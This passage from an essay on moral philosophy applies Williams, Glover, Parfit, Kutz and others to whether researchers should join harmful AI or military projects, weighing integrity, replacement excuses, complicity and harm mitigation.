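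Williams thought this ignored how people are related to their own actions. George may have built his life around opposing chemical weapons. A utilitarian counts the satisfaction George gets from that commitment, adds it to everyone else's, and expects him to drop the commitment if doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. But it would do so only because of what other people plan to do. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant acting from the convictions most deeply one's own.

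In Williams's second example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot 20 captives, and their captain offers to free 19 if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one. Williams thought a utilitarian was wrong about George but probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. So he didn't hold that integrity always outweighs consequences, although people sometimes attribute that view to him. He also doubted that the distinction between acting and letting things happen could settle such cases.

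Williams only sketched what separates George from Jim. He asked how far an objection to killing is really an objection to people being killed, and how much it matters that the people at risk are present rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere. In the second respect, most alignment jobs are like George's, because nobody can point to 19 people who will live if the researcher accepts. Someone who has found a dangerous fault in a model about to be released, and is the only person able to fix it, is closer to Jim.

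### When the charge of self-indulgence is fair

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams took up the accusation that people who refuse are protecting their own virtue at others' expense. He granted his critics the hardest case, in which refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to something worse, though few decisions about AI jobs are that certain. Even in that case, he argued, the accusation is about a person's motive, so critics can't prove it just by showing that the refusal had bad results.

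A generous person thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one enjoys thinking about how generous he is being. Williams compared a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts to preserve his image of himself as a great Tristan. A utilitarian can have the same fault if he abandons someone who depends on him, supposedly for the general welfare, but really cares about being a virtuous utilitarian. By the same reasoning, a researcher who joins a frontier developer is self-indulgent if she mainly values being the responsible person in the room.

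People who refuse to take part often say that evil may come into the world, but not through them. Williams thought these words express no particular motive. The speaker may fear contamination, be too proud to give in to pressure, or hate what the job involves. Rorvig's complaint about AICRAFT was mostly about what armies do with AI, which shows concern for other people, whether or not he is right about the project. Personal sacrifice, such as Coxon giving up his shares in Anthropic, is also some evidence of sincerity, though people sometimes make sacrifices for the sake of their self-image.

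Even when the charge is accurate, it proves little about the decision. A researcher's vanity or selflessness doesn't settle whether they are right to turn down a job.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to consequentialism. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he considered a scientist who justifies working on chemical weapons by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. He observed that if this excuse is good enough, it covers almost any wicked job, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

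Glover separated this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they find 100 beans on every plate, and each bandit takes one bean from each. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed no one. Yet the villagers go as hungry as they did the first time. Glover answered that each bandit did a hundredth of the harm to each of 100 people, which adds up to one lunch.

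An engineer who writes 1 percent of the code for a harmful system therefore can't treat her part as zero. But this doesn't settle the case where another engineer would have written the same code, because the harm would then have been just as great without her.

Against the excuse about replacement, Glover pointed to side effects:

- The refuser can look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do.
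- A refusal on principle slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among scientists, and the refuser can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.
- Someone who takes the job in order to work slowly has to deceive an employer every day. Glover doubted that people can easily keep such dishonesty, or the self-disgust it may cause, out of the rest of their lives.

The last point is a serious problem for George, but not for an alignment researcher who openly does what her employer hired her to do. Glover also admitted that side effects don't always favor refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept. That is close to George's situation, so by Glover's method, George could well be right to take the job that Williams thought he should refuse.

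*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) shows how replacement affects the credit people can claim. Four people can raise a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them or save ten other lives alone. If the fifth person joins them, the ten die and no more miners are saved. Dividing the credit equally would give each of the five 20 lives, which wrongly makes joining look better than saving the ten. Sophie, the graduate in MacAskill's example, would likewise save one extra life a week at the charity, not ten.

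The same way of counting seems to imply that some murderers do nothing wrong. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did. Derek Parfit concluded in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act itself harms no one.

Parfit didn't extend this to everyone involved in a harm that would have happened anyway. In another of his cases, a poisoner has given a man a drug that will kill him painfully within minutes. A bystander can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thought the bystander should do it, because the man was about to die anyway and the other person would live. He held only the poisoner responsible for the harm.

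Many people can also cause harm together when each person's part is too small to notice. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each imperceptibly increase the pain of a thousand victims. He thought they act wrongly because of what they do together, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan told the New Statesman (2025) that this solution is open to dispute. One question is whether someone who adds an undetectable amount to each of a thousand people's pain does something as bad as putting one victim in agony.

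Parfit later withdrew the appeal to groups in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft that separates whether an act is wrong, given all the facts, from whether the person deserves blame. If neither of the two shooters knew about the other, each is to blame for attempting murder, although neither shortened the victim's life. If people know that others will cause the harm anyway, it matters whether refusing would make anything worse. If it wouldn't, and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will refuse too, a consequentialist should refuse. This supports joint refusals by several developers, but it doesn't cover refusing a job when the replacement would do more damage.

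An example can show when the excuse works. An agency is building software that will wrongly put 1,000 people on a watch list, and offers an engineer the job of finishing it.

| Circumstances | People wrongly listed if she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| Her replacement would do exactly the same work | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| She would correct errors that the replacement would leave in | 600 | 1,000 |
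| She would correct the errors, but there is a 50 percent chance that nobody replaces her | 600 | 500 on average |
| She would correct the errors, but also build an extension that the replacement would have refused to build | 1,100 | 1,000 |

In the first row, someone else would have done the work, but this gives her no reason to accept. In the second, accepting spares 400 people. That advantage disappears once the chance that the post stays empty reaches 40 percent, so she needs some evidence that the agency would fill it. In the last row, she can be excused for finishing the original system because her replacement would be careless, but this doesn't excuse building the extension, which adds 500 names.

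### Answerable without making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that anyone who knowingly joins in a wrong is answerable for what the group does, even if their own contribution makes no difference. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no ordinary crew member affected the outcome. Kutz still holds each crew member accountable, because each had a "participatory intention", meaning that he intended to do his part in the raid.

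Someone can be answerable without deserving punishment. Peter Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that for an airman, being answerable may call for regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with postwar Germany. He thinks something would be morally wrong with one who said he didn't care what happened because he hadn't affected the number of deaths.

The engineer in the first row of the table intends to do her part in building the watch list. Kutz would hold her accountable for the list, even though it would have included as many innocent people without her.

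Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, objects that nobody can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. He thinks accomplices make a difference through what the main wrongdoers do. Kutz (2007) acknowledges the puzzle that the wrong would often have happened without the accomplice's help. Katz, who writes about shoppers and the harm behind the goods they buy, argues that a person can contribute causally without making a difference. One of the two bullets may have helped kill the man even though the other would have been enough. If Katz is right, the engineer contributes to the false listings, and her argument that she isn't responsible is weak even if complicity requires a causal contribution.

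None of this shows that she should refuse. Jim may be right to shoot one captive, but he will still have killed a man and have reason to regret it. Similarly, a researcher can be right to join a harmful project and still be answerable for her part in it.

### Taking part or limiting the damage

An alignment researcher may reply that she only reduces the harm and takes no part in it. Doctors have long had to draw this distinction. The American Medical Association's ethical code forbids them to take part in executions. A doctor may treat a frightened prisoner by giving him a sedative before the execution if he asks for it, but may not help the prison carry out the execution by monitoring his vital signs or advising on the injection.

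One act can both reduce the harm a wrong does and help the wrong happen. A doctor who makes sure that a prisoner is unconscious spares him agony, but may also enable an execution that would otherwise stop, as one did in California in 2006 when doctors refused to take part. Military doctors face a similar problem when they treat wounded soldiers who may then return to an unjust war.

In *The Tortured Patient* (2011), Chiara Lepora and Joseph Millum discussed an even harder case, where torturers ask a doctor to treat their prisoner. Treatment may help the torturers continue, but refusing leaves the prisoner without care. They concluded that treating the prisoner can make the doctor complicit and still be the right thing to do, depending partly on what the patient wants and what is likely to happen. Mitigating a harm can therefore involve taking part in it, and sometimes justifies doing so.

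For alignment work, much depends on whether the project would go ahead without it. AE Studio argued that armed forces can't field systems that hide their aims. If so, a researcher who solves that problem for a harmful weapon removes an obstacle to its use, much as the doctor does at the execution. But the Department of War told its leaders to accept imperfect alignment when the alternative is delay. If the department would field the weapon anyway, the researcher's work can only change how the weapon behaves, which is closer to treating the wounded.

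It is hard to praise alignment work as both essential to deployment and harmless mitigation. If the work is essential, withholding it could delay the system, and premise 1 is false for that system.

The kind of task also matters. A researcher who tests a targeting system and publishes its failures, or who can block its release, limits the harm. One who improves its accuracy against targets she thinks the army shouldn't attack helps cause the harm, even if her employer calls both jobs alignment. Work that makes the system mistake fewer bystanders for soldiers falls between these, because it protects people but may also make commanders more willing to use the weapon.

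Herlinde Pauer-Studer (2018) argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that people can be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the institution they work for. If a researcher's role is to make a model do whatever the customer intends, her success is measured by the customer's aims, and she can do the job perfectly while the customer uses the model for something terrible. A role that lets the researcher judge the system by the safety of the people it affects gives her more room to mitigate harm, provided that her employer accepts unwelcome results.

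### The consequentialist reply

Glover thought that people who refuse to take part in a wrong, when taking part would reduce it, usually keep their own hands clean while others suffer for it. He illustrated this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel tries to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back into the lake.

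Glover also denied that people lose their integrity by overruling their feelings. He might be repelled by experiments on animals, think about their value to medicine, and decide through ordinary moral reflection that his first reaction was excessive. He wanted anyone who proposed an absolute rule against weapons research to explain why that rule should be absolute and how many others would be.

Consequentialists can still admire people who refuse. Glover thought that honesty, loyalty and a horror of killing are very useful traits, even though they sometimes lead people to the wrong decision. Williams replied that this separates the person from the act too sharply. He wondered what is left of the claim that George should have decided otherwise if it is good that George is the kind of man who can't make chemical weapons, and such a man would refuse. A consequentialist can answer that the refusal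 made things worse for other people. But Williams is right that nobody can have George's horror of these weapons and also set it aside whenever the calculation requires.

Gardner's position narrows the gap between the two sides. He believes that everyone has reason to prevent wrongdoing, and that other people's wrongs matter no less than one's own. But people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs, because they know more about them and have more control over them. A researcher can be sure that she won't build a surveillance tool, but she can only guess what her replacement would build, or whether she could restrain a company from inside. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has reason to be wary of doing a definite harm to prevent a speculative one.

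Both sides can agree that someone who refuses to work on a project shouldn't claim to have prevented it if it went ahead without her. Anthropic can say that it rejected the Pentagon's terms, but not that it kept the Pentagon from getting AI on looser ones. If several refusals together stopped a project, each person who refused can claim part of the credit. Otherwise, she can say only that she didn't help.

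Someone who takes part can't justify every task by saying that someone worse would otherwise do it. She has to compare what she does in each task with what that person would actually have done. Her employer can nearly always name somebody less careful, so if that were enough, she could agree to anything. She can guard against this by writing down, before she accepts the job, which tasks she would refuse no matter who else might do them.
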